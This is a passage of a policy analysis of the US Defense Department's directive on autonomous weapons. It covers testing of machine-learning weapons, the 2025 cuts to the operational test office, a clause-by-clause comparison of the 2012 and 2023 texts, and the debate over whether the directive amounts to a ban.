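Several requirements in the 2023 text apply to these cases. One is that trained operators must readily understand the controls, which would be hard to reconcile with a launcher that fires when its crew meant only to prepare it. Testers also need to know how tired, overloaded or frustrated operators become, but instruments on the weapon cannot record this. The test office's 2026 report notes that surveys are often the only way to find out, and calls for better-designed ones.

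Testing does not help if nobody acts on the results. According to the task force, Patriot's trouble with identification signals had appeared in many training exercises, but the Army went to war with the problem unsolved.

The task force also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot batteries, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two shootdowns amount to a failure rate per observation far too low for 300 or even 30,000 tests to detect. A weapon that monitors the sky all day needs a much lower error rate than one that a crew fires twice a year, and an "acceptable" rate means little unless officials also specify what they are counting.

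### Why learned software is harder to test

Engineers could at least read Patriot's classification rules. If the rule is that anything flying above a certain speed and descending at a certain angle counts as a missile, testers can work out which aircraft would match it and then fly one. They can also test just above and just below each limit.

Machine learning gives them no such rule. Developers show the software thousands of labeled pictures, and a training process adjusts a very large set of numbers until the software's answers match the labels. Nobody writes down what a missile launcher looks like. If most of the launchers in the pictures stood on sand, the software may have learned to rely partly on sand to identify them. Test pictures from the same collection would share this flaw, so the drone could score very well and then fail in snow. Retraining it on pictures with snow might fix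 that but also cause unnoticed changes in its answers about farm machinery.

The Department's web page on *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging" and comprehensive testing as challenging for many AI components. The think tank CNAS (2025) adds that good technical scores for a module, or even a whole system, may not translate directly into good performance in operations. For example, image software that identifies 98 percent of launchers may be of little use to a crew if the remaining 2 percent are the ones the enemy has camouflaged. CNAS wants testers to keep revising what they measure as they learn more, as companies do when they develop AI.

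CNAS observes that a crash or malfunction puts people at less risk when the vehicle is uncrewed, and recommends that the Department adapt its test safety rules accordingly. Testers could then put a drone boat in conditions too dangerous for a crew, though they would still need to protect anyone nearby, especially if the boat carried live weapons.

Since reissuing the directive, the Department of Defense has published detailed guidance for testers. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, rests partly on the directive's authority. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier, engineering stage. A companion guidebook (2025) covers autonomous systems and includes a section on the directive.

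General testing policy has moved more slowly. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department's policies for both the main acquisition route and the faster "middle tier" route did not consistently follow leading practices, such as involving testers early. According to a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the Department had addressed none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August. Early and repeated testing matters a great deal for machine-learning software because developers may have to collect new data and retrain the whole model to fix a flaw found late.

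The operational test office proposes to combine results from contractors' tests, developmental tests and early use by troops, and to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up sooner. This would increase the sample size, since 300 government trials could become several thousand. But it would also mix results from different versions of the software, and from trials whose conditions the manufacturer chose. A thousand contractor flights in good weather would do little to tighten the bound for a contested battlefield.

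### The cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had gone to troops without adequate testing. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, and does not answer to the services that want the weapons. The 2023 text of the directive gives the office these jobs:

- overseeing standards for realistic operational tests, including tests of later changes
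- judging whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards for testing
- setting standards for the data that programs collect after fielding
- approving operational and live fire test plans for major programs and any others on its oversight list
- working with the services to spot changes that call for more tests

In a Department of Defense memorandum dated 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the Department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. He also ended the office's contractor support, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

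The order to drop "non-statutory" functions may cover some of the office's jobs under the 2023 directive, because a directive is not a statute. Setting data standards for autonomous weapons after fielding, for example, may have no equally specific basis in law. The memorandum does not mention the directive or list the functions to be dropped. After the order, the directive still assigned the office the same jobs, but the office had far fewer people to do them.

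A GAO audit lists 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. (The Warren letter, also citing GAO, gives a starting figure of 126.) The land warfare group had 19 positions before the order and only five in January 2026, while the cyber group was almost back to its former size.

The testing office's funding has so far fallen much less than its staff. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows $348.7 million for operational testing in fiscal 2025 and $336.1 million enacted for 2026, although news reports described a budget cut of almost 80 percent. The request for 2027 drops steeply, to $112.4 million. Congress had by then passed a law requiring the Secretary to request enough for the office to do its duties. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argue that the Department is not complying.

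The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO attributes the reduction to several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. A drone off the list must still go through every test in the directive, but unless it is a major program, the office no longer has to approve its operational test plan or judge the results. That leaves more judgment to the service that wants the drone. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would still oversee the developmental tests, and senior officials would see the evidence if the drone needed their approval.

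The list includes few programs on the middle tier route, which skips some of the usual acquisition steps. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, yet covered only 15 of roughly 110 by February 2026. The office's staff told GAO they worried the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live fire tests. Doing so with a weapon covered by the directive would be a breach, because the directive's testing requirements apply on every route. But a service can neglect those requirements more easily when nobody outside it is checking.

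GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the reorganization streamlined some processes and reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff reported taking on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when the contract supplying it stopped. They believe weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the figures on staffing and on the middle tier route support them.

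Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office could speed up fielding but might remove critical independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). According to CBS News, Robert Behler, who led the office in the first Trump administration, said the cuts would prevent it from meeting its obligations to Congress. Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth put in charge, wrote in the 2026 annual report that the office had kept its objectivity and independence while concentrating on its legal duties.

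For autonomous weapons, the loss of specialists may matter more than the number of positions. Somebody has to notice that a drone's test pictures all come from one desert, or that an update has changed what triggers an attack. A generalist covering twice as many programs is less likely to notice these things. The directive also leaves the office to direct much of the retesting after a weapon's first operational tests.

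Outsiders have also lost a way to check weapons testing. By the end of July 2026, the Department had removed the office's annual reports from its public website, including some that had been there for years. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to compile detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That risk is real, since the reports describe flaws in current weapons. But the reports were unclassified, and the law requires an unclassified version for Congress. On 17 August, the watchdog group POGO found the files still accessible on the same site and posted its own copies.

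According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate's draft defense act would add to the shrunken office's duties by requiring it to ensure that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. The directive now spreads that duty across several officials and the services. The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses would be especially useful to testers because they are likely to be more common than deaths and can reveal the same fault earlier. The update that NSPM-11 ordered could instead shorten testing. In June, the Office of Senator Gallego asked the Department how it would limit the risks if the new text did so to get weapons into the field faster.

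## What did the 2023 revision change?

The 2023 revision kept the human judgment standard, the core definition of an autonomous weapon and the two-stage senior review. The Department added duties for designers and reviewers, rewrote several definitions and exempted more defensive weapons from the senior review. In the Department's news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official called the update "a clarification, not a major change". That is a fair description of most of the edits but not of the new exemptions, because some weapons that needed three senior officials' approval under the 2012 text no longer do.

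The Department of Defense's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, attributed the update to changes in the Department and the world, and to the requirement to reissue directives periodically. Horowitz told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, Breaking Defense reported. He also said that the 2012 text had left some things unstated, which may have added to confusion about the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

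Outside the Department, Kahn (2023) largely accepted this account in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*. She thought the revision clarified the directive without changing much of its substance.

### The two texts side by side

The table compares the directive's 2012 text, including the 2017 administrative edits, with its 2023 text. "Tightens" marks a change that requires more of the people who build, approve or use a weapon, and "loosens" marks one that requires less. *DoW Directives*, the Department of War's official list, still showed the 2023 text without amendments in August 2026, after NSPM-11 had ordered an update.

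| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints | Tightens |
| Risks to non-targets | No separate point in the review | Officials must check that the design and planned use account for them | Tightens |
| Auditable, explainable technology | No requirement | Required for every weapon covered | Tightens |
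| AI ethical principles | None existed yet | Weapons with AI must follow them | Clarifies |
| Monitoring after fielding | Tests after changes to the weapon | Also a watch for changes in surroundings, data and use | Tightens |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No rule on when they need a new review | New review if the weapon differs substantially | Tightens |
| Record of exemptions | No requirement | Required before development and before fielding | Tightens |
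| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, not a type of target | Clarifies, and tightens for anyone who had read it broadly |
| "Formal development" and "fielding" | No definitions | Defined; fielding includes prototypes in operational use | Clarifies |
| Help with the review | No working group | A working group advises and prepares the paperwork | Clarifies |
| Purpose of testing and training | They "will ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | They "will provide sufficient confidence" of it | Loosens |
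| Supervised defense of bases and crewed platforms | Exempt for static defense of bases and onboard defense of platforms | Also exempt for networked defense from elsewhere | Loosens |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | Needed senior approval | Exempt if the targets are equipment | Loosens |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No specific rule | Loosens |
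| Waiver | Did not extend to the legal review | No exception for the legal review | Loosens |
| Military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice Chairman | Loosens slightly, by moving the decision down a rank |
| Targets of exempt defenses | Anything except "humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" | Clarifies |
| Person at the controls | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person | Little or none |

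Scharre's commentary lists the Vice Chairman among the 2012 reviewers, but the 2012 text names the Chairman. The civilian reviewers changed because the Department split its acquisition office in two in 2018. Under the 2012 text, the same three officials reviewed a weapon before development and again once it was finished. Now only two of the three who approve development also review the finished weapon.

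### More for reviewers to check

The 2023 revision increased the number of points for officials to check from five to seven before development and from six to seven before fielding. *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* (Emmons, 2023), a short notice published two days after the release, incorrectly reported that the approval criteria had not changed. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the directive "doesn't change the approval requirements", but he was explaining, correctly, that senior officials, not the working group, still make the decision.

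The added check on risks to non-targets addresses what Scharre considers a central worry about autonomous weapons, that they will attack the wrong target. An official in 2012 who feared that a drone might mistake buses for missile launchers could have objected under the points on failures, testing or law, but the 2023 text makes the risk to non-targets a separate question.

A smaller edit changed one word in the review criteria. In 2012, reviewers had to verify that a design minimized the probability "or" consequences of failures, and the 2023 revision replaced "or" with "and". A missile that seldom failed but caused a catastrophe when it did would have met the old requirement, taken literally. Other parts of the 2012 text already used "and", so the drafters may simply have been correcting a mistake.

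Including the AI principles in the directive changed less than their prominence suggests, because they had applied to the Department's AI since 2020. Horowitz explained that autonomous weapons would have to follow them like any other system that uses AI. Scharre says it had been unclear how the principles and the directive fitted together. The requirement for auditable and explainable technology is similar to the principles but goes further, covering every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those that run on hand-written rules.

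Reviewers must now assess whether a design allows enough human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes". Scharre welcomes this because how forces use a weapon affects its safety and even its lawfulness. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a scholarly comparison of the two texts, treats this as a limitation because forces may later use the weapon in ways nobody envisioned. The objection has some merit, but commanders must keep to the approved use, and a modified weapon needs a new review if its mission changes substantially.

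Kahn praises the rule that an existing weapon needs review if a modification makes it autonomous. The 2012 text already implied this, because it required approval for any autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, regardless of its origin, but stating the rule explicitly still helps. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the new rules on modification could address the old criticism that armed drones escaped proper review because they first entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

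### Defenses that no longer need approval

The 2012 exemption for supervised defenses covered "static defense of manned installations" and "onboard defense of manned platforms". Scharre reads this as requiring the weapon to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The requirement is explicit for platforms, because of the word "onboard", but only implied for installations, by "static" and by the general condition of "local defense".

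The 2023 text expressly covers weapons that defend an installation from another location over a network. An interceptor battery on a hill could protect a base several miles away while its supervisor watches a screen at the base. This arrangement suits the Pentagon's plans to spread out its defenses, but it may leave nobody close enough to shut the weapon off by hand. The text keeps the phrase "local defense" without defining how far away a weapon can be and still qualify.

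Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon may keep firing if the network fails and its remote supervisor can no longer see or command it. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot did in 2003. The directive neither permits nor forbids this. It exempts only operator-supervised weapons, and a battery that keeps firing after losing its only supervisor is hardly operator-supervised.

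The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is the clearest loosening in the revision. Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. He argued that the armed robot dog in his example could fight a tank formation it happened to wander near.

A service that sent the robot out to find tanks could not honestly call that defense. But the text does not require that anyone attack the robot first, or even approach it, so a program office could describe a fairly aggressive weapon as defensive.

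### When the link fails

The 2023 revision removed the rule on lost communications, a change that neither Scharre's commentary nor Human Rights Watch's review discusses. Suppose jamming cuts the radio link to an armed Army drone on its way to destroy a particular missile launcher. The 2012 text required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on such a drone could not search for a second launcher, though it could still attack the one its operator had chosen.

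Much of the old rule still applies indirectly, because a drone that can choose new targets after losing its link meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. If its designers intend it to work that way, it needs senior review unless another exemption applies. The 2012 text also allowed senior officials to approve weapons that fell outside the rule, so the rule was not an absolute ban.

The loss of the old rule matters more for drones that choose new targets by accident. The old rule specified how engineers must make the weapon behave, whereas the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what people intend. For accidents, the 2023 text relies on the limits of time and area and on a general duty to minimize failures, including those caused by degraded communications. A tester could check compliance with the old rule by switching off the radio and watching what the drone did. A careful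 tester would probably still do that under the new text, but no clause specifically requires that the drone not choose new targets when it loses communications.

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a "softer requirement" than "ensure", and Human Rights Watch agrees. It credits Michael Klare with noticing that "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the 2023 text and never in the 2012 text.

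They are right about the wording, but no program could meet the old standard. Even 300 flawless trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, so testing cannot "ensure" that a weapon will work against an enemy who adapts. The new phrase reflects this limit more accurately. Its weakness is that someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The 2023 section on testing also keeps the stricter word, since its stated aim is still to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

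Human Rights Watch also infers that, under the new wording, a weapon will count as sufficiently robust once the Department takes the required measures. That criticism applies at least as well to the 2012 text, which stated flatly that the same measures "will ensure" robust weapons.

The revision also loosened the rules on retesting. The 2012 text prescribed regression tests, which check whether a software change has broken something that used to work. The 2023 text calls for the best methods available, which Scharre considers an important change because the technology changes so fast. It also gives the operational test office more discretion over how much retesting each change needs. That discretion became riskier two years later, when the office lost most of its staff.

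Readers disagree about the 2023 glossary's new explanation of "minimizing" failure, which accepts unintended engagements at "acceptable levels". *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive* argues that it makes the standard stricter, because the law of war generally excuses honest and reasonable accidents, while the directive now tolerates only those within acceptable levels. This argument compares the 2023 text with the law rather than with the 2012 directive, which told designers to minimize failures and offered no such allowance. Compared with the 2012 text, the new explanation loosens the duty or at best clarifies it.

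### The waiver and the lawyers

Under the 2012 directive, the Deputy Secretary could waive the senior review except for its requirement for a legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception. Legal reviews are still mandatory, because a separate paragraph makes the services responsible for reviewing the weapons they intend to buy or modify. After a waiver, however, the three senior officials no longer have to confirm that the legal review is complete before troops receive the weapon.

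The services' legal reviews "should ensure" consistency with the law under the 2012 directive and "must address" it under the 2023 revision. Changing "should" to "must" made the duty firmer, but changing "ensure" to "address" weakened it, because a review can address a question without resolving it.

Waivers may also be easier to request. The 2012 text joined the three officials who could request one with "and", while the 2023 text lists four joined by "or". Scharre takes this to mean that, in theory, the officials no longer all need to agree. The 2012 wording could also have meant that each official could ask alone, in which case the change only clarified the rule. The revision also shortened "urgent military operational need" to "urgent military need", which might cover a need that does not arise from current operations.

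Human Rights Watch objects to the waiver as a loophole carried over from 2012 but does not mention that the 2023 revision widened the clause. The International Human Rights Clinic's summary wrongly describes testing as a condition for getting a waiver rather than for approval.

### Humans, operators and targets

Scharre considers the change from "humans as targets" to "materiel targets" a simplification that doesn't change the substance. Kallenborn sees "a lot of vagueness" in the new phrase. Critics who opposed exempting attacks on crewed vehicles had a weak argument under the old wording, though a slightly better one than they have now. They could say that choosing a crewed tank as a target might count as choosing the soldiers inside. The argument was weak because the 2012 exemption also covered defenses such as Patriot, which can shoot at piloted aircraft.

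*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive* offers a more ambitious reading, arguing that dropping "human" before "operator" allows for operators that are not human. The glossary defines an operator as "a person", and American law often counts corporations as persons, so a company's decision software might one day activate a weapon. Scharre, citing the same definition, had joked that there was no need to worry about "bots controlling bots".

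The texts favor Scharre. The 2012 glossary also defined an operator as a person, so the adjective "human" was redundant. The 2023 text describes the operator of a remotely operated platform as someone "not physically on the platform", which suits a person better than a corporation, and it still requires *human* judgment over the use of force. Keeping the adjective would have avoided the argument and had no drawback.

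It is less clear whether the new definition of "unintended engagement" is broader or narrower than the old one. In 2012 the term meant force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, and in 2023 it means force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the definition no longer covers a strike that hits its intended target but also damages civilian infrastructure nearby. An official told campaigners that the aim was to broaden the term.

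Each side is partly right. A missile that flies at an ambulance and misses causes no damage, so only the new definition clearly covers it. Read literally, the old definition covered any damage to something nobody had targeted, including a broken window beside a lawful target. Both versions still mostly cover Human Rights Watch's example, because both include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The revision also added commanders to the definition, so an attack that an operator intended but the commander did not can now count as unintended.

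### Who welcomed it

Supporters and critics agreed that the revision made autonomous weapons easier to pursue, but they disagreed about whether that was good. Kahn valued a process that could keep up with the technology without stifling it. Mary Wareham told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and that it facilitated American development of these weapons. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the geographic limit was an improvement but thought the more specific procedures might speed up development.

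Wareham's description is accurate, but it leaves out how many requirements the 2023 text adds for weapons that do go to review. A drone built to hunt radars faces more checks than it would have in 2012, while a supervised gun on an uncrewed boat can be exempt from all of them. The revision therefore shifted senior officials' attention from defensive weapons toward offensive ones. That is a change of policy even if, as Horowitz has said, each edit answered a question about the old text.

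In March 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons to the Geneva talks, using the revised American definition. The draft also placed the duty to apply the law of war on "human operators and commanders". *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive* takes the word "human" as a hint that other operators might not be human, but it more naturally shows that the six governments expected people to be held responsible for these weapons.

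## Is the directive a prohibition or a procedure?

The 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive both let senior officials approve lethal autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Neither is a ban, although many people mistook the 2012 version for a temporary one. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the conditions impose any real limit.

### The moratorium reading

Campaigners for a ban did much to spread the idea that one already existed. Human Rights Watch (2013) called the 2012 directive the "world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons", though one with significant loopholes. Its longer review explained that, for up to ten years, the directive allowed autonomous weapons to use only non-lethal force unless senior officials waived the policy. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that this fell short of a pre-emptive ban.

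Other accounts were similar. The International Human Rights Clinic's *The need for new law to ban fully autonomous weapons*, a memorandum for delegates to the Geneva talks, described the American policy as "generally prohibiting their use" for five to ten years. Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy* repeated the moratorium claim and quoted Spencer Ackerman of *Wired*, who wrote that the Pentagon wanted to prevent its armed robots from effectively automating the decision to harm a person.

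The layout of the 2012 directive made it easy to misread as a ban. It listed the weapons that "may be used" without senior approval: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defenses that do not select humans as targets, and autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming. A drone that hunts for targets and kills people is not on the list, so someone who stopped reading there could conclude that it was prohibited. But the next paragraph allowed three officials to approve other weapons. Human Rights Watch seems to have treated this approval as an exception to a ban, when it was the ordinary route for weapons not on the list. A separate waiver allowed the Department of Defense to skip that approval in an emergency.

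The expiry date was routine for a Department directive, though it also made Directive 3000.09 look like a moratorium, which usually ends on a set day. If the directive had lapsed in 2022, the duty to obtain senior approval would have lapsed too, and autonomous weapons would have faced fewer restrictions than before.

As late as 2019, the Pentagon said no weapon had needed the senior review. To outsiders, the United States therefore seemed to behave much as it would have under a moratorium, even though the directive allowed weapons that passed the review.

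Mark Gubrud objected to the misreading early on. In *US killer robot policy*, an article for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, he complained that the policy was "widely misperceived as one of caution" and cited a Defense Department spokesman to rebut the idea of a ten-year moratorium. When the Department released the 2023 text, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The Congressional Research Service has also corrected the news reports. It notes that senior officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, which they could hardly have said if the directive already forbade it.

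In May 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) referred to the directive's "policy of self-restraint", which it thought would be hard to sustain if other countries deployed these weapons. By 2023, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was telling reporters that the directive was not a policy of self-restraint. The revision had exempted more defensive weapons, but it had kept the basic rule that three officials may approve a lethal weapon that searches for its own targets. Wareham's description therefore also fits the 2012 text.

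### Is there a weapon the reviewers must refuse?

The 2023 text names no class of weapon that officials must always reject. They may approve weapons that target people, weapons for use in cities and weapons whose software keeps learning after launch. By contrast, the UN convention under which the Geneva talks take place has a protocol that prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. A country that has joined the protocol may not use such a laser, regardless of test results or official approval.

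The reviewers' discretion has limits, however. The Department of Defense requires them to "verify" seven points before development and seven before fielding, and an official who knows that a point is false cannot honestly verify it. Suppose the Navy proposes a drone that would search for ships indefinitely, over any distance, without contacting an operator. The drone would fail the requirement to complete engagements within the time and area its users intend. Even if the review were waived, that requirement would still apply, because it also appears in the directive's general policy, which the waiver does not lift.

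Under a less noticed provision that applies before weapons are reviewed, the services and defense agencies may "consider for support only" weapons that are technically feasible, lawful and consistent with the directive's standards. If the Navy knowingly funded a drone whose search nobody could limit, it would breach the directive even before the review.

The directive therefore does prohibit some things, but its prohibitions concern properties of a weapon that engineers can often change. If they gave the Navy's drone a boundary and a two-hour timer, officials could approve it. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons that attack people, a timer would make no difference, and engineers would have to give the weapon different targets or have a person select its targets.

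Some of what the directive forbids was already illegal. The law of war prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A drone that attacked every moving vehicle in a city would be unlawful even without the directive. The directive's two review lists add little to these prohibitions, since their items on legal review require only that lawyers have *completed* one. The fielding list also requires demonstrations that people can use the weapon lawfully, but the directive bars illegal weapons most plainly in its rule about which weapons the services may support.

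The directive goes beyond the law of war mostly in what it requires of engineers and testers. No general rule in that law specifically requires a control panel that trained operators readily understand, data sources that experts can audit, or proof that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly. The directive's limit on time and area also goes further than the law in some cases. In wartime, a drone that searched the open ocean for enemy warships might be lawful without any fixed limit if it recognized them reliably and spared hospital ships and neutral vessels, but the directive would still require a limit.

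### The case that the directive is only a process

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic make the fullest case against relying on the directive. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every weapon must allow "appropriate" human judgment, but the directive does not define the word.
2. The Department itself decides whether a weapon meets the standard.
3. It does not disclose its decisions, so outsiders cannot check them.
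4. In an urgent case, the Deputy Secretary can waive the review.
5. Nothing is absolutely forbidden, so the Department can develop any autonomous weapon that its own officials are willing to approve.

The directive is also weak on enforcement. The 2023 text sets no penalty for a wrongful approval and gives nobody outside the Department a way to challenge one.

Vague standards are common in law, and they sometimes work. Drivers must take "reasonable" care, for example, and generations of judges have explained what that means in published decisions, which lawyers can use to advise clients. The directive's standard cannot develop this way in public because the Department does not publish its decisions. If officials approved one drone and rejected another because its operators had too little time to think, outsiders would not learn how much time is enough. The critics are right that secrecy makes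 the vagueness much worse.

The Department must report some of its decisions to Congress, which now requires annual lists of approvals and refusals and prompt notice of waivers. Lawmakers can question officials about a weapon or refuse to fund it, but they would need to know enough about it to object. The public would probably not see the lists.

The directive does limit officials' choices somewhat. "Appropriate" is vague, but it is much easier to tell whether a drone has a working timer. An official who approved a drone without one would be breaking a fairly clear rule, even if nobody outside the Department found out. Human Rights Watch, which calls for bans, accepts that several of the requirements, properly applied, could help keep some human involvement. It also recommends transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, which would improve the existing procedure.

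The deepest disagreement is over how to treat risk. The 2023 text does not require weapons to avoid all risk by never engaging targets. Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging might be the right answer for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control. Under the directive, officials weigh a weapon's dangers against its mission, but the campaigners think some weapons should not be eligible for that weighing, however well they perform in tests.

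### The case that the process has substance

Defenders of the directive can point out that only two of the fourteen points on the review's two lists refer to the disputed phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The others concern matters such as test evidence, training, cybersecurity and risks to people who are not targets. A weapon that nobody can confine or test properly should fail several of them. For instance, if testers could not work out why a drone's software mistook ambulances for troop carriers, officials would struggle to verify that the drone was reliable under realistic conditions.

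This is a good reply to anyone who calls the review an empty formality, but it is less persuasive against the complaint about vagueness, because many of the other points also use vague words. Training must be "adequate", and testing plans must meet a "sufficient standard". Two careful officials could look at the same 300 trials and disagree about whether they were enough.

The defenders' next argument is that three officials must agree, so any one of them can stop a weapon. To see how much this might help, suppose each official would spot a serious flaw half the time. If they judged independently, all three would miss it only one time in eight:

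0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

In practice, the three officials are unlikely to be that independent. The same working group prepares the papers for all of them, so they may all miss a flaw that the papers omit. They also serve under the same Secretary of Defense, and all three will feel the pressure if he has publicly demanded a weapon by the end of the year. The requirement for unanimity works best when the officials have different concerns, for example if the military reviewer worries about friendly aircraft while the technology chief doubts the software.

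Defenders can also argue that the review deters poor proposals before they reach the officials. A service has to pay for tests, write doctrine and justify its weapon to people outside its own chain of command. If autonomy would make a missile only slightly better, the program manager may decide it isn't worth the trouble. This is plausible, and it would be a real restraint even though it leaves no record.

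But a review may burden a small team with a safe and useful drone more than a large program with a risky missile. The large program can handle the paperwork with its hundred lawyers and engineers, while the small team may give up. Part of the deterrent may also come from the mistaken belief that the directive bans autonomous weapons. Once officials correct that belief, some of the restraint disappears, and what remains depends more on the directive's actual criteria.

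### The complaint that it holds back useful weapons

The belief in a ban also spread inside the Pentagon, to the frustration of officials who wanted more autonomous weapons. Writing for the defense site War on the Rocks, Horowitz lists three myths that had built up over time:

- that the directive prohibits some or all autonomous weapons
- that it requires a human in the loop for each tactical use of force
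- that it regulates research, experiments and prototypes

He argues that these myths prevent the Department from expanding autonomy "with responsible speed".

The text supports him on the first two. The third is only partly a myth. Early prototypes need no senior approval, but the 2023 text expressly applies to the design, development and testing of weapons, so it would also be a mistake to assume that the directive does not apply to prototypes.

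Bondar and Mande argue more broadly for speed in their CSIS paper. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," they write, because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. They cite Russia's V2U drone, which they describe as fully autonomous and free of the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries accept. They want American forces to start experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises now.

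The senior review does not apply to early prototypes in exercises, so it does not stand in the way of that recommendation. Bondar and Mande also do not blame the directive for most of the delays they describe. They put more weight on the services' habit of building separate, incompatible software and on ambitious plans whose results take years to reach soldiers.

The complaint is therefore more convincing as a criticism of how people misunderstand the directive than as a criticism of the directive itself. Better guidance would address the myths Horowitz describes, and the Department could issue it without removing any requirements.

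### What a ban would look like

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps its victims, proposed a combination of bans and limits in May 2021. It recommended that countries prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- unpredictable ones, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- those designed or used to apply force against people

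It would allow other autonomous weapons under strict conditions. They could attack only certain targets, such as objects that are military by nature. Countries would also limit how long, how widely and on what scale the weapons operated, keep them away from civilians, and make sure a person could supervise them and switch them off in time.

Human Rights Watch supports a similar structure. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and would regulate the rest. It acknowledges that the 2023 directive also distinguishes between people and equipment as targets, but says it does so mainly by relaxing the rules for weapons that attack equipment.

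The following examples show where the ICRC's proposal would change the result.

| Proposed weapon | Law of war | 2023 text | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone that attacks any moving vehicle in a city | Illegal, because it is indiscriminate | The services may not support it | Banned |
| A drone that hunts warships on the open ocean without any limit on time or area | May be legal if it identifies them reliably | Not allowed without a limit | Not allowed without a limit |
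| A drone that hunts enemy soldiers in a set area for one hour | May be legal if it spares the wounded and those who surrender | Officials may approve it | Banned |
| A drone whose software keeps learning in flight | Depends on whether people can still use it lawfully | Officials may approve it if the evidence satisfies them | Banned if people cannot sufficiently predict its effects |
| A drone that hunts military radars in an empty desert for two hours | May be legal | Officials may approve it | Allowed, with a person able to supervise it and switch it off |

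The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is much closer to the directive than the other proposed ban is. Whoever applied it would have to decide what "sufficiently" means, which is much the same problem an American official faces in deciding whether tests provide "sufficient confidence". A country that wanted a new drone could claim to understand it well enough. A treaty would at least let other governments dispute that claim, and it could require countries to share evidence.

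A ban on targeting people would be a much sharper break, because enemy soldiers are normally lawful targets and the ban would outlaw some attacks that the law of war now permits. Reviewers would no longer need to decide whether the drone in the third row had a good enough safety record. Verification would still be difficult, since software that recognizes trucks might need only an update to recognize people. But if investigators found that a country had deliberately set a drone to target soldiers, the country could not use good test results as a defense.

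### The American position and the Geneva talks

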